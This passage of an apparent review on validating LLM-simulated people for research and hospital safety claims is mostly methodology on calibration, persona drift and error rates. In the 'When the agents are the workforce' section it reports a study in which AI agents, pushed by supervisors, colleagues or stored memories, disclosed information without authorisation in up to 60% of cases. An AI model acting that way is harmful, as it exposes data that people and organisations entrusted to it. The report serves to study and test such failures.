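Taillandier and colleagues list three ways language models make the problem worse. Agents drift towards behaving like an average person, they lose track of their early instructions in long runs, and researchers often let them see information that real people would not share. They also argue that safety training may filter out conflict and aggression, so that simulations miss plausible disasters. The war game supports only part of this argument, because its simulated players hardly argued with one another but were still willing to attack.

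The rules of a simulation affect its results, as do the people in it. In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) argue that results can depend mainly on who acts when and who sees what, which researchers often treat as technical details. In the re-enacted nuclear accidents, for example, the leader spoke first in every round. If the hospital collected doubts on anonymous forms at the ward meeting, all ten nurses might report theirs whatever their colleagues did. A simulation consisting only of conversation would not reveal this solution.

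### Planning an evacuation

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with five officials on a university's emergency team, who used simulated people to help with planning. In the first version, 100 agents played students reacting online to a lockdown announcement. The officials were worried about misinformation, but they couldn't check the results because they had little access to what people had written in past emergencies. The officials and researchers switched to simulating the graduation ceremony, which is held every year and is easy to observe.

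The officials asked for a realistic number of people, aisles and bottlenecks, attendees with limited mobility, and volunteers directing the crowd, and their criticism shaped the next versions. In a version with 3,000 agents, one official noticed that people collided long before reaching the exits, so volunteers would be most useful further inside. The team used recordings of this simulation to help train volunteers for the May 2025 ceremony.

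The simulation in the training material had no families in it, which proved to be a serious omission at the ceremony. More than half of those present were family and friends. Afterwards, students went looking for their relatives, and the worst congestion formed near the family seating.

Li and colleagues rebuilt the simulation with nearly 13,000 agents, including families. Three officials judged that its crowds now moved as they would expect at a normal ceremony. But the researchers had added the families after watching the same event, so this was not an independent check. Comparing the simulation with the following year's ceremony would be a fairer test.

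The team used the new version to compare emergency plans. GPT-4.1 chose each agent's destination and wrote its messages, while conventional software moved the agents through the crowd. In a simulated storm, opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time needed to evacuate 80% of the agents by 23%. Moving the volunteers, one of the officials' main ideas, made little difference.

The university began a feasibility review of the exit. It adopted two other proposals from the project: separate procedures for different types of emergency, and training volunteers to direct both nearby and distant groups when a threat affects only part of the stadium.

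No emergency occurred at the ceremony, so the researchers could not compare the evacuation results with real behaviour. The benefit of the northwest exit probably depends mostly on the stadium's layout, since the exit is close to the main bottleneck between students and families. The 23% figure also depends on how many people would stop to look for relatives during an alarm, which the researchers could not observe at a calm ceremony. Li and colleagues found that the officials' trust in the routine scenario carried over to emergencies. That trust explains why the officials used the results, but it is not evidence that the results were right.

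The officials cared less about exact predictions than about whether the simulation could justify a change in training, staffing or announcements. The simulation's mistakes were useful too, because correcting them made the officials put into words what they knew from experience. A hospital could likewise show its nurses a simulated shift and ask what was wrong with it, so that the information about nurses would come from the nurses themselves.

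### A simulated company

Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, simulated a software company for a year. Its 15 agents played a boss, managers and workers in three departments. They broke yearly goals down into quarterly, monthly and weekly plans, delegated the tasks and saved their work in a shared store for use in later tasks.

None of the measures of realism compared the simulation with a real company. The researchers judged the division of labour by calculating how far it departed from an experienced IT manager's ideal, which gave the data analyst, for example, 15% of tasks. To check whether the agents followed their plans, language models read the company's records and marked each task as completed or not, and people reviewed a tenth of these decisions. With Gemini 2.0 Flash playing the staff, the simulated company met 82% of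 its monthly goals on time and 93% eventually.

The marking instructions were generous, since a task could count as complete once the agents had started on the goal. Even a strict completion rate would be hard to interpret as a sign of realism, because real companies also miss deadlines and abandon plans. Without their completion rates, a reader can't tell whether 93% is too high.

The common store also removes an important source of human error. On a real ward, the night nurse may never learn that the day nurse doubted the tool's advice about a patient. If the simulated nurses had a store like this one, the night nurse could look up that doubt. The design helps agents behave consistently for a year, but it makes the simulation less suitable for studying failures of communication.

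Zhu and colleagues argue that real companies are difficult to study because outsiders can't see many internal decisions or rerun events under different conditions. They do not present the simulated company as a copy of a real one. Their main aim was to produce coherent plans and documents. Their tests suit that aim, but are not evidence of how often a human organisation forgets a task or misunderstands an instruction.

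### When the agents are the workforce

Companies already use AI agents for office work and software development, and *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies when such agents do harm. Its agents also have supervisors and colleagues, but they do not represent human employees.

The researchers gave six leading models 210 tasks, each under 16 sets of conditions. A simulated supervisor, other agents and the tested agent's stored memories could each encourage caution, encourage risky behaviour or stay neutral. When none of the three encouraged risky behaviour, the tested agents disclosed information without authorisation in 16.5% of cases. The rate was 60.1% when two of the three encouraged it and 50.3% when all three did.

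These results don't depend on the models resembling people, because a company could deploy the same models that the researchers tested. If the hospital wanted an AI agent to manage its patient records, it could test the agent this way without collecting data on its staff.

The same transcript can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. Suppose an agent hands over a patient's file because an impatient doctor demands it. If the agent is the hospital's own record-keeping software, the hospital has found a fault it needs to fix. If the agent is playing a human clerk, the hospital has learned little until it finds out how real clerks respond to the same demand.

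Luo and colleagues also report that several patterns in their agents' behaviour match research on human misconduct at work, including the effects of abusive supervisors and badly behaved colleagues. But the harmful supervisor in these tests both applied pressure and asked outright for things like restricted material. An agent that complies may be following instructions, whereas a mistreated employee may do damage that nobody asked for. The researchers note that the mechanisms differ in people and agents.

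The study shows that the behaviour of 2026 models can depend strongly on what supervisors and colleagues tell them, even though character descriptions had no clear effect on the older models in the war game. It does not establish whether people would be influenced as strongly. To estimate how often its record-keeping agent would disclose a file, a hospital would also need to know how often real doctors make such demands.

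### Is the problem new?

Researchers simulated groups long before language models existed. In a traditional *agent-based model*, each simulated person follows simple rules, such as moving house when too few neighbours are like them, and the researcher observes what happens to the whole population.

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies that used language models to play the people in social simulations. About half included some objective comparison with outside data, but 15 relied entirely on subjective judgements, sometimes made by another language model, such as whether the behaviour looked believable. Most studies reported only one run, so readers can't tell which results would recur.

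Larooij and Törnberg partly blame the cost. They estimate that a run with 100 agents cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in mid-2025 and $100 with GPT-4.1, and that a thorough test of different settings could take 1,000 runs. Repeating a simulation a few times can cost much less. Zhu and colleagues paid $17.84 to simulate their company's entire year with GPT-4o-mini, so ten repetitions would have cost less than $200.

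Simulated users who write like people may still spread a rumour differently, because its spread depends on which posts they share. One of the reviewed studies compared the group behaviour of simulated users and people on Reddit, where early likes and dislikes influence later ones. Both showed this herd effect, but it was stronger among the simulated users.

Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, in *Too human to model*, argue that more realistic agents would not solve the problem, because a model explains something by leaving most of reality out. Their example is a model from 1969, in which Frank Bass described how a new product spreads:

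new adopters = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

Here F is the share of people who have already adopted the product, p is the influence of advertising, and q is the influence of other adopters. The hospital could use the same equation with F as the share of nurses who have stopped checking the tool's advice. If p is 0.01 and q is 0.15 per month, 1% of the nurses stop checking in the first month. Once half of them have stopped, another 4.25% of the nurses follow in the next month. The hospital can lower q to see what would happen if colleagues had less influence.

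In a simulation where nurses talk to each other, the researchers have to decide how many conversations represent a month, how much small talk to allow, and how easily a nurse's character can change. If too many simulated nurses then stop checking, the researchers have no parameter like q to lower and can only rewrite the prompts and try again. Zeng and colleagues describe the result as an "uncanny valley", in which agents are more realistic than simple rules but still recognisably unhuman. They consider such agents better suited to training and role play, where the conversation is itself the purpose.

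But traditional models were hard to validate too. Their designers often made up the rules, and different rules could produce the same overall pattern. According to Larooij and Törnberg, researchers could almost never replicate one another's models, and some published findings turned out to be caused by software bugs. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that tracing causes is difficult in conventional simulations, though they think language models make it harder.

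The hospital's equation has the same weakness. If nobody has counted how many nurses stop checking each month, a q of 0.15 is as much a guess as a persona prompt. But the hospital can see that guess and try a hundred other values in a few seconds. A guess spread across the wording of a prompt and the training of a language model is much harder to find and vary. With either method, the hospital would have to observe real nurses working together to find out which guess was right.

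## Correcting simulations with prompts, training and human data

A hospital that has observed some real nurses can use the data to adjust the simulation until the simulated nurses behave more like the real ones, or it can leave the simulation alone, measure its error and remove that error from the results. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call the first approach repair and the second *statistical calibration*, and they argue that only calibration comes with a statistical guarantee. Repairs are still useful because calibration helps more when the simulation predicts people well.

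### Limiting what a simulated person can remember

Instructions to know less have had limited success. When Huang told a simulator to use only the knowledge the user had shown, it kept checking facts. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) gave six models reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 had taken. The models averaged 96% to 99%, compared with 69% for the pupils, although the prompt told them to answer like a typical ten- or eleven-year-old who might make mistakes. Balog and Bakken took information away from the models instead.

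The researchers then split the task into two steps. The model read the text and noted up to four facts. The software then deleted the text, and the model answered the questions from its notes. In a variant, the model saw each question first and could note two facts that seemed relevant. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The third column is 0 when two groups' scores have the same distribution, and the last column shows how well the question difficulties for each group match those for the pupils.

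| Who answered | Gap from pupils' average | Difference in distribution of scores | Correlation in which questions were hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another group of pupils | 2.6 points | 0.006 | 0.90 |
| Model told to act as a pupil | 28.5 points | 0.713 | 0.29 |
| Model with four facts per text | 3.1 points | 0.086 | 0.30 |
| Model with two facts per question | 23.8 points | 0.470 | 0.45 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 points | 0.518 | 0.41 |

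The four-fact limit greatly improved level fidelity. The other five models also improved, ending 4 to 13 points from the pupils' average. Balog and Bakken took the number four from research on human memory instead of fitting it to the pupils' scores, which makes the result more convincing.

But the limit hardly helped to predict which questions pupils would get wrong. Random guessing predicted this better, presumably because both guesses and pupils are more often right on true-or-false questions than on questions with several boxes to tick. A simulated nurse with the same weakness would make about the right number of errors, but with different patients from a real nurse, so it would be a poor guide to what a second nurse would catch.

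The improvement in spread also needs careful interpretation. Every simulated pupil had the same instructions and the same limit, so nothing made one of them consistently weaker than another. Their scores differed because of chance and the different texts they had, whereas some real children read better than others.

Simpler corrections did worse. When the researchers turned randomly chosen correct answers into wrong ones until the average matched, the correlation with question difficulty fell almost to zero. When they prompted two models to answer as a below-average pupil, the prompt had little effect on one of them. They tested the memory limit only on these reading tests. A hospital would have to test whether any such limit reproduces nurses' errors, many of which don't come from forgetting what they have read.

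### Richer personas and training on human conversations

Researchers often try to correct a simulation by adding detail to the persona, but giving digital twins even 500 earlier answers from a real person only slightly improved how well the twins ranked people. An added detail can also change behaviour it shouldn't affect. In an example from *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), changing only a simulated user's attitude to risk also changed the colour of phone case the user chose.

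Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) compared personas with *fine-tuning* (training an existing model further on new data) in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small assistant in the same way, except that each practised with a different simulated user. Some of these users were ordinary models playing a role, and another was a model fine-tuned on what real people had written to ChatGPT.

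In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulated user beat the original assistant 58% of the time. The assistant trained with a role-playing simulated user won 51% of the time, no better than chance. In a larger test with language models as judges, the win rate over the original was 55% after training with a plain role-playing user, 61% with varied personas and 68% with the fine-tuned user. Using a larger model for the fine-tuned user raised the win rate to 75%, but larger role-playing models brought no clear gain.

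The benefit of fine-tuning therefore held in new conversations with real people. However, the study measured how useful a simulated user is for training, which is none of the four kinds of fidelity. The gains over plain role play were largest in creative writing and similar tasks, with no clear difference in mathematics or programming, where answers are right or wrong. Triage is more like mathematics and programming, so the study provides little evidence about whether fine-tuning would make a simulated nurse's errors more realistic.

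In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated user of the same name on human conversations, people's own accounts of why they wrote each message, and 13 habits that make users difficult, such as changing their requirements or not answering a clarifying question. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82% to 84% of customer-service tasks when leading commercial models played the user, compared with 63.6% with real users. When MIMESIS or another specially trained simulator played the user, the success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of the rate with real users.

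The apparent large gain in level fidelity is uncertain because the human figure may come from a different agent. That figure is identical to the success rate that Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues reused it, some of the gap for commercial models comes from GPT-5.5 being a better agent than GPT-5.2. A simulated user that brought GPT-5.5's success rate down to 63.6% would then be harder to serve than real people.

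Phan and colleagues had agents practise with either MIMESIS or GPT-5.5 as the user, then tested them with nine other simulated users. The agents that had practised with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 points, compared with 26.1 for those that had practised with GPT-5.5. No people took part in this test. The researchers rewarded MIMESIS for showing the 13 habits, so they partly chose how often it is uncooperative.

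### Staying in character

A correction that works at the start of a conversation may become less effective as the conversation continues. *Persona drift* is the gradual loss of an assigned character as a conversation gets longer. One suggested cause is that the persona prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text the model is processing.

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, simulated students with ADHD telling a friend about their day at school. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns with four models. After every four turns, language models rated the student's symptoms on an 18-item clinical scale. Repeating the whole persona prompt during the conversation reduced persona drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. Reminding the model only when drift appeared worked no better than reminding it on a fixed schedule.

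The best method reduced the simulated student's drift from its early behaviour by 87%. Another model compared the latest symptom ratings with those from the start of the conversation and wrote an instruction about any symptoms that had faded or grown too strong. Some of the reduction was to be expected, because the instructions were based on the same ratings used to measure drift. The experiment also compared the student only with its own earlier behaviour, so it shows that the character became more consistent, not that it resembled a real student. Perfect consistency would also be unrealistic in a simulated nurse, because real nurses get tired during a shift.

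### How much depends on the analyst

Every correction adds choices that can decide the result. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways. The set-ups differed in the model, how random its answers were, how much information it received about each person, and whether it answered the questions together or separately. Cummins then calculated the correlation between the belief that people get what they deserve and a preference between Black and White Americans.

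The correlation was 0.26 among the real people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 among the simulated people, depending on the set-up. The closest set-up used GPT-3.5 at a temperature (the setting that controls randomness) of 1 and gave 0.24. The same set-up gave 0.00 at a temperature of 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. Set-ups that did well on one measure often did poorly on another. For example, those that ranked people more accurately on the first attitude tended to estimate the correlation slightly less accurately.

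Eighty-five people is a small sample, and human results vary too. When Cummins split the real participants into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. Simulated correlations typically differed from those in a half by 0.26, so an average set-up was nearly as informative as about 40 more people. But a researcher without human data can't tell an average set-up from a bad one. Cummins found similar variation when reanalysing a well-known 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues, where the agreement between human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 depending on the set-up.

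A safety team could easily take advantage of this without meaning to. If it keeps revising the prompt until the simulated nurses look sensible, it may stop at the version that makes the tool look safe. Hullman and colleagues describe a safeguard in which the team lists all the cases it wants to draw conclusions about and collects human answers to a random sample of them. It uses part of the sample to choose the prompt and the rest to measure that prompt's accuracy. This gives a fair estimate of accuracy on the listed cases, but not on cases that arise next year.

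Conclusions drawn from highly accurate simulations can still be wrong. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet an analysis based on them was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the errors are related to the factors being compared. If a simulation makes experienced nurses slightly too careful and novices slightly too careless, the overall acceptance rate may be right while the estimated effect of experience is badly wrong.

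### Realistic answers and realistic effects

The same problem affects the comparison a hospital is most likely to make, between an old screen and a new one. An effect is the difference between two averages, so

error in the effect = error with the new screen − error with the old screen

If the simulated acceptance rate is 20 points too low with both screens, the errors cancel and the simulated difference between the screens is exactly right. A simulation that is 3 points too high with one screen and 3 points too low with the other is much closer to the real rates, but it gets the difference wrong by 6 points, which may be as large as the real difference.

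*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested how often this matters. It used an experiment in which 59,508 people from 62 countries saw one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. The experiment measured their belief in climate change, their support for climate policies, and how much of a tedious task they completed to have trees planted. Three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, simulated every participant from a profile. Li and Ji compared the simulations with conventional regression models fitted to human answers. Results are in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

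| Method | Average gap between a person's real and predicted answers | Average error in a message's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional regression | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 |
| Language models, basic prompt | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 |
| Language models shown similar people's answers | 22.8–25.0 | Worse than the basic prompt in 8 of 9 comparisons |
| Language models told to reason from a psychological theory | Mixed changes | 5.4–5.8 |

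With the basic prompt, the language models predicted individual answers almost as well as regression did, but their errors in predicting the messages' effects were twice as large. Showing the models real answers from similar people made the simulated answers more realistic but most of the predicted effects less accurate. For the tree-planting task, Claude's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points, even though the examples came from people who had seen the same message. A team without human results for a new message would have had to choose its prompt by realism, and would have picked the one with these examples. Across countries, the correlation between errors in individual answers and errors in effects was only 0.10.

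One reason is that the models linked attitudes and actions too closely. Among real people, the correlation between believing in climate change and working for the trees was 0.11. Among those GPT-4o-mini simulated, it was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt. The reasoning prompt also gave the most accurate estimates of effects, so a simulation can be less realistic in one respect and still give better estimates in another. The clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study showed a similar gap between trusting advice and acting on it.

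Li and Ji found no consistent relationship between realism and accurate effects in two more climate experiments, with 20,785 people. Larger models might do better, and other subjects might differ, but exaggerated effects are a known problem elsewhere. Hullman and colleagues describe a comparison between models and 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but, depending on the model, also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A hospital that tested a useless redesign on simulated nurses could therefore easily conclude that it worked.

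### When the screen changes the nurse

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model given the same persona in two experimental conditions may play a different person in each. In a real experiment, random assignment means that similar nurses see each screen. Showing both screens to one simulated persona may not achieve this. A prompt that says "a 30-year-old man" describes millions of people, and the model fills in the rest from everything else in the conversation. If a health coach uses technical language, the model may play a serious athlete, and if the coach speaks in general terms, it may play someone who rarely exercises. The comparison is then between different people as well as different coaches.

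Suppose that experienced nurses accept 20% of the tool's wrong advice and novices accept 40%, whatever the screen looks like. The persona prompt doesn't mention experience. With a plain screen, the model plays an experienced nurse 30% of the time. With a screen full of statistics, it does so 80% of the time. The simulated acceptance rates are

plain screen: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 40% = 34%

statistical screen: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%

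The new screen appears to prevent 10 percentage points of errors but has no effect on any nurse.

Lin and colleagues detect such shifts by asking simulated people about something the treatment couldn't have changed. A screen can't alter how many years a nurse has worked, so the answers should be the same in both conditions. The researchers add up the differences in how common each answer is and divide by two, which gives 0 for identical groups and 1 for groups with no answers in common. In the example, the result is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5.

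The tests covered six models in two settings. In one, simulated people read a leading statement before a political survey question. In the other, simulated people talked to an assistant that praised or criticised a book or film. The treatment often changed traits such as the simulated person's race or political party. In the film setting, this drift was small for the two smallest and oldest models, perhaps because they were worse at inferring what kind of person would be in the conversation.

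The remedy is to specify more of the persona in advance, but the details have to be relevant. In the survey setting, adding region, income, education and marital status initially made the drift worse for several models. Adding answers to questions closely related to the treatment and the outcome usually reduced it, and the estimated effect then stabilized. The experiment included no human results, so it can't show whether the effect stabilized at the right value.

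For the hospital, relevant details would include experience and familiarity with AI tools. Each detail also narrows the range of people the model might simulate, as topic-specific personas did in the study of security behaviour. A team that adds details to make its comparison fair can therefore make the simulation less accurate at reproducing the variation among real people.

### Adding human answers to the estimate

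Calibration accepts that the simulator is wrong and measures by how much. The hospital asks some real nurses to judge cases and runs the simulation on the same nurses' profiles and the same cases. It also runs the simulation on a much larger number of trials without human answers. The *prediction-powered estimate* combines the two:

estimate = mean simulated answer in the large set + mean of (human answer − simulated answer) in the human sample

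Suppose simulated nurses accept 8% of the wrong advice in 50,000 trials. In another 200 trials, real nurses accept 30% and their simulated counterparts accept 9%. The corrected estimate for real nurses is 8% + (30% − 9%), or 29%. The simulation's bias affects both the 8% and the 9%, so subtracting one from the other cancels it on average, however large it is.

How precise the estimate is depends on its variance. With N simulated trials and n human ones, where s is the simulated answer and y the human answer,

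variance = Var(s)/N + Var(y − s)/n

Running more simulations shrinks the first term almost to zero. The second term depends on how well the simulation predicts each human answer. If it predicts them poorly enough, y − s varies more than y does, and the hospital would have gotten a more precise estimate from the human answers alone. When human and simulated answers have the same variance, this happens whenever their correlation is below 0.5.

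Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, found exactly this problem in surveys of diet, economics and politics. With 100 human answers, the simple correction was on average about as precise as using only 57 to 68 of those people and no simulation. The solution is to give the simulation a weight, w:

estimate = w × mean of s in the large set + mean of (y − w × s) in the human sample

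The bias still cancels for any fixed w. With unlimited simulated trials, the variance is

(Var(y) − 2w × Cov(y, s) + w² × Var(s)) / n

This is smallest when w = Cov(y, s)/Var(s). Substituting that value gives Var(y) × (1 − r²)/n, where r is the correlation between human and simulated answers. A sample of n people alone would have a variance of Var(y)/n, so with the simulation's help

n people are worth n / (1 − r²)

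| Correlation between human and simulated answers | What 200 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 |
| 0.3 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.8 | 556 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

Digital twins' answers had a correlation of about 0.2 with those of the people they simulated, which would add the equivalent of eight people to a sample of 200. A simulator that predicts the same answer for every person adds nothing, because answers that don't vary can't correlate with people's real answers.

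### What calibration assumes

The guarantee holds only under three conditions. First, the nurses and cases in the human sample have to come from the same population as those in the large simulated set, or the team has to reweight them to match. If only keen day-shift nurses volunteer, the correction is valid only for nurses like them. Second, the team can't have used the same human answers to train the simulator or choose its prompt, because the simulator would then look more accurate on those answers than it is elsewhere. Third, the same model and prompt have to produce both sets of simulated answers, so updating the model between the two would invalidate the correction.

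The usual confidence intervals need a reasonably large human sample with independent answers. Two hundred trials from ten nurses contain less information than 200 trials from 200 nurses. Calibration also only brings the estimate closer to what nurses do in the human test. If they check more carefully because they know someone is watching, the estimate will have the same bias.

The hospital also needs new human data when it simulates a new screen. The correction for the old screen measures the simulation's error on that screen, and Li and Ji's results give little reason to expect the same error on a different one. To calibrate the simulated effect of changing screens, the hospital should test real nurses with both.

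The average can also improve while the estimate for some group gets worse. When Krsteski and colleagues applied a whole-population correction to seven subgroups in the diet survey, the error fell in six of them but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. A hospital concerned about night shifts would need enough night nurses in its sample to calibrate the simulation for them separately.

### How much the simulation adds in practice

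Without correction, the simulated averages in Krsteski and colleagues' surveys were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. Weighted calibration reduced the error to between 3% and 5%. The corrected estimates relied mostly on the human answers, since the best weights for the simulation averaged only 0.05 to 0.3. At best, adding the simulation made an estimate from 100 people as precise as one from 114. Hullman and colleagues report a similar gain from a study of moral dilemmas, where 10,000 human decisions combined with 100,000 simulated ones were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions. By the formula, both gains correspond to a correlation of about 0.35.

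In the blog post *Validating language models as study participants*, Hullman attributes these small gains partly to a "noise ceiling", the limit on how well anything could predict such variable behaviour. The ceiling is low for the nurses with shared hard cases, who miss 60% of the errors in two kinds of case and 10% in the other eight. Even a simulator that gave exactly these probabilities couldn't predict whether a particular nurse would miss a given error. Its correlation with the nurses' actual answers would be 0.5, so 200 trials would be as informative as 267 without the simulator.

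If the same simulator gave a single yes or no for each case instead of a probability, the correlation would drop to 0.25, and the 200 trials would provide only as much information as 213 trials without the simulation. It is therefore worth running the simulation many times on each case and averaging the answers, which removes the simulation's randomness from the comparison but not the nurses'.

Prompting and fine-tuning can help by raising the correlation between simulated and human answers. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) found that leading models improved substantially when their prompts included real answers from the same survey. But human answers used this way are no longer available for correcting the simulation's results. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and correction, and the error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for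 correction.

The hospital also has to decide how to divide its human trials among different cases. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes collecting more human answers to questions where much variation remains after the correction, and using past surveys to predict which questions those will be. The hospital could similarly ask fewer nurses about sprained ankles, if simulated and real nurses have always agreed on them, and more about feverish children.

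### Errors too rare to observe

These corrections work best for common errors. Suppose that nurses make a dangerous error once in 1,000 opportunities. In 200 human trials, there is an 82% chance of seeing no such errors. The hospital then has no example of the error to compare with the simulation. Every human answer is the same, so the hospital can't calculate a correlation or choose a weight. If one error occurs, the observed rate is 1 in 200, five times the true rate.

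Zero errors still set a limit on how common the error can be. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 200 trials without an error, the hospital can say only that the rate is probably below 1.5%. It needs about 3,000 error-free trials to support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to support a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000.

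A good simulator wouldn't close this gap. Even if a correlation of 0.8 made 200 trials as informative as 556, the bound would still be about 0.5%, and the formula is unreliable when the human sample contains few or no errors. High correlations are also hard to reach for rare events. If a simulated nurse made every error the real nurses make but erred ten times as often, in 1% of trials instead of 0.1%, its correlation with them would be only 0.31, and it would increase the effective size of the human sample by 11%.

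Such a simulator would be more useful for deciding which cases to give to real nurses. Suppose it marks 1% of cases as risky, and these contain 90% of the real errors. Nurses would err on 9% of the marked cases, so 100 human trials on those cases would produce about nine errors. Hullman and colleagues describe a form of calibration that allows this uneven sampling, provided the hospital knows each case's chance of selection.

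The remaining errors are spread over the other 99% of cases, at a rate of about 1 in 10,000. A hundred human trials on those cases would almost certainly produce no errors, which would only put an upper bound of 3% on the error rate. Although the hospital would have learned a lot about the errors that real and simulated nurses share, it would know very little about those that only real nurses make, such as clicking the wrong button.

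## Which safety claims simulated error can support

Simulated nurses that make errors at an unrealistic rate can still be useful to a hospital, depending on the safety claim it wants to support. The five kinds of claim rest on different premises, some of which do not require the simulated nurses to resemble real ones.

### Withstanding a stated error

A hospital might claim that if a nurse accepts a wrong "not urgent" rating, a later check will still get the patient to a doctor in time. Engineers test such claims by *fault injection*, deliberately putting a fault into a system and observing what happens. The hospital could take 300 patients whom the tool had wrongly rated as not urgent, enter that rating in a test copy of its software, and count how many the later check catches. Nobody has to predict the nurse's error because the test specifies it, so a line of code that always clicks "accept"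 would work as well as a language model.

The 300 patients must be ones the tool actually gets wrong, because the later check may find the same patients difficult. The test must also include the consequences of the error. For instance, a nurse who believes a patient isn't urgent may wait two hours before taking another temperature. If a person does the later check, the claim also depends on that person's error rate, and the hospital needs human data to estimate it.

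Fault injection can also set an upper limit on the risk. Suppose the tool rates 5% of patients as less urgent than they are, and an automatic check misses 1% of those errors. Even if nurses accepted every wrong recommendation, 0.05% of patients, or one in 2,000, would be treated as less urgent than they are. Every error the nurses caught would lower that figure. The limit leaves out errors that nurses introduce by overriding correct advice, which the clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study did about 16% of the time. The hospital would have to inject those errors separately.

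### A path to failure

Suppose that in one run, a simulated nurse records a feverish child's stiff neck in the comments box and accepts the tool's rating of level IV. The later check covers only the vital signs, so nobody acts on the stiff neck. The hospital can claim that this path to failure exists only if the run used the real tool and software and the hospital knows that a person could take each step.

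A nurse can repeat the simulated steps on a test copy of the system and see in a few minutes whether the software allows them. If it won't save a fever without a separate answer about neck stiffness, the error can't happen that way. A check like this is necessary because simulated people sometimes do things that real people would not, such as when a simulated customer introduces itself as the customer service agent.

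The nurse should judge whether the simulated steps are possible, even if a good nurse would not take them. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, many engineers might have said that no competent crew would cut back the cooling water during a leak, as the crew there did. A simulation is most useful here when it finds a sequence of steps that experts would have dismissed.

CREAM is an older method of predicting human error in which analysts consider how a person's thinking might fail at each step. Forester, Dang and colleagues, in *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis Methods from the International HRA Empirical Study*, found that it was good at anticipating errors that other methods might overlook but did not adequately separate probable errors from possible ones. Simulated transcripts have a similar strength and the same limitation. In addition, 500 runs without a failure would not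 show that no path to failure exists.

### Comparing two designs

The claim that nurses catch more wrong advice when the tool's screen shows its reasons requires effect fidelity for that change. The simulation only has to get the direction of the effect right if the hospital wants to say which screen is better, but it also has to get the size right if the hospital wants to say that the new screen prevents ten errors in a hundred. The simulation should also count how often nurses override correct advice, because a screen that makes them suspicious of all advice will lead them to catch more of the tool's errors but also to make new ones.

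Hullman and colleagues describe two large collections of experiments in which the correlations between simulated and human effects were roughly 0.5 and 0.85. Simulations therefore give some indication of which changes matter most, but they also produce many false effects.

Suppose that 30 of 100 possible redesigns help and the other 70 make no difference. In the comparison with 156 published experiments, simulations detected as many as 81% of real effects and reported false ones in as many as 83% of the other cases. At those rates, a simulation would detect about 24 of the useful redesigns and report false effects for about 58 of the useless ones. If half of the false effects looked like improvements, the hospital would see 24 real improvements and 29 false ones. This example is pessimistic because it uses the highest figures among several models. Some of the effects counted as false may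 also have been real but too small for the original experiments to detect.

A simulation with this many false alarms can still help a hospital choose what to test. The hospital needs about 290 independent human judgements per screen for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 30% to 20%, so comparing ten screens would take 2,900 judgements. If it uses the simulation to pick one promising screen to test against the current one, it needs only 580. The final claim is then based on what the nurses did. A poor simulation might lead the hospital to discard the best screen and miss an improvement, but that would not make the claim false.

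### An error rate

To claim that nurses accept fewer than one in ten wrong recommendations, the hospital needs human data on the same task. The nurses in the test should resemble those who will use the tool, and the mix of wrong recommendations should match the mix the tool produces. If half the errors in the test concern sprained ankles but most of the tool's real errors concern feverish children, the test will give the wrong rate.

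Testing a claim about a rate this high takes a manageable amount of data, though rarer errors require far larger samples. If the true rate were 10%, nurses would accept 12 or fewer of 200 wrong recommendations only about 3% of the time. A result of 12 or fewer therefore supports, at the usual 95% level, the claim that the true rate is below 10%. A result of 13 would narrowly miss that level. This assumes 200 independent trials, ideally from 200 different nurses. A simulation that predicts individual answers well can make the estimate more precise, but the human trials are still necessary.

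The hospital should also expect the figure to go out of date. Nurses who check the tool carefully in its first month may check less after a year of mostly correct advice. A new version of the tool may make different errors, and nurses may be better or worse at noticing them.

### No unacceptable failure

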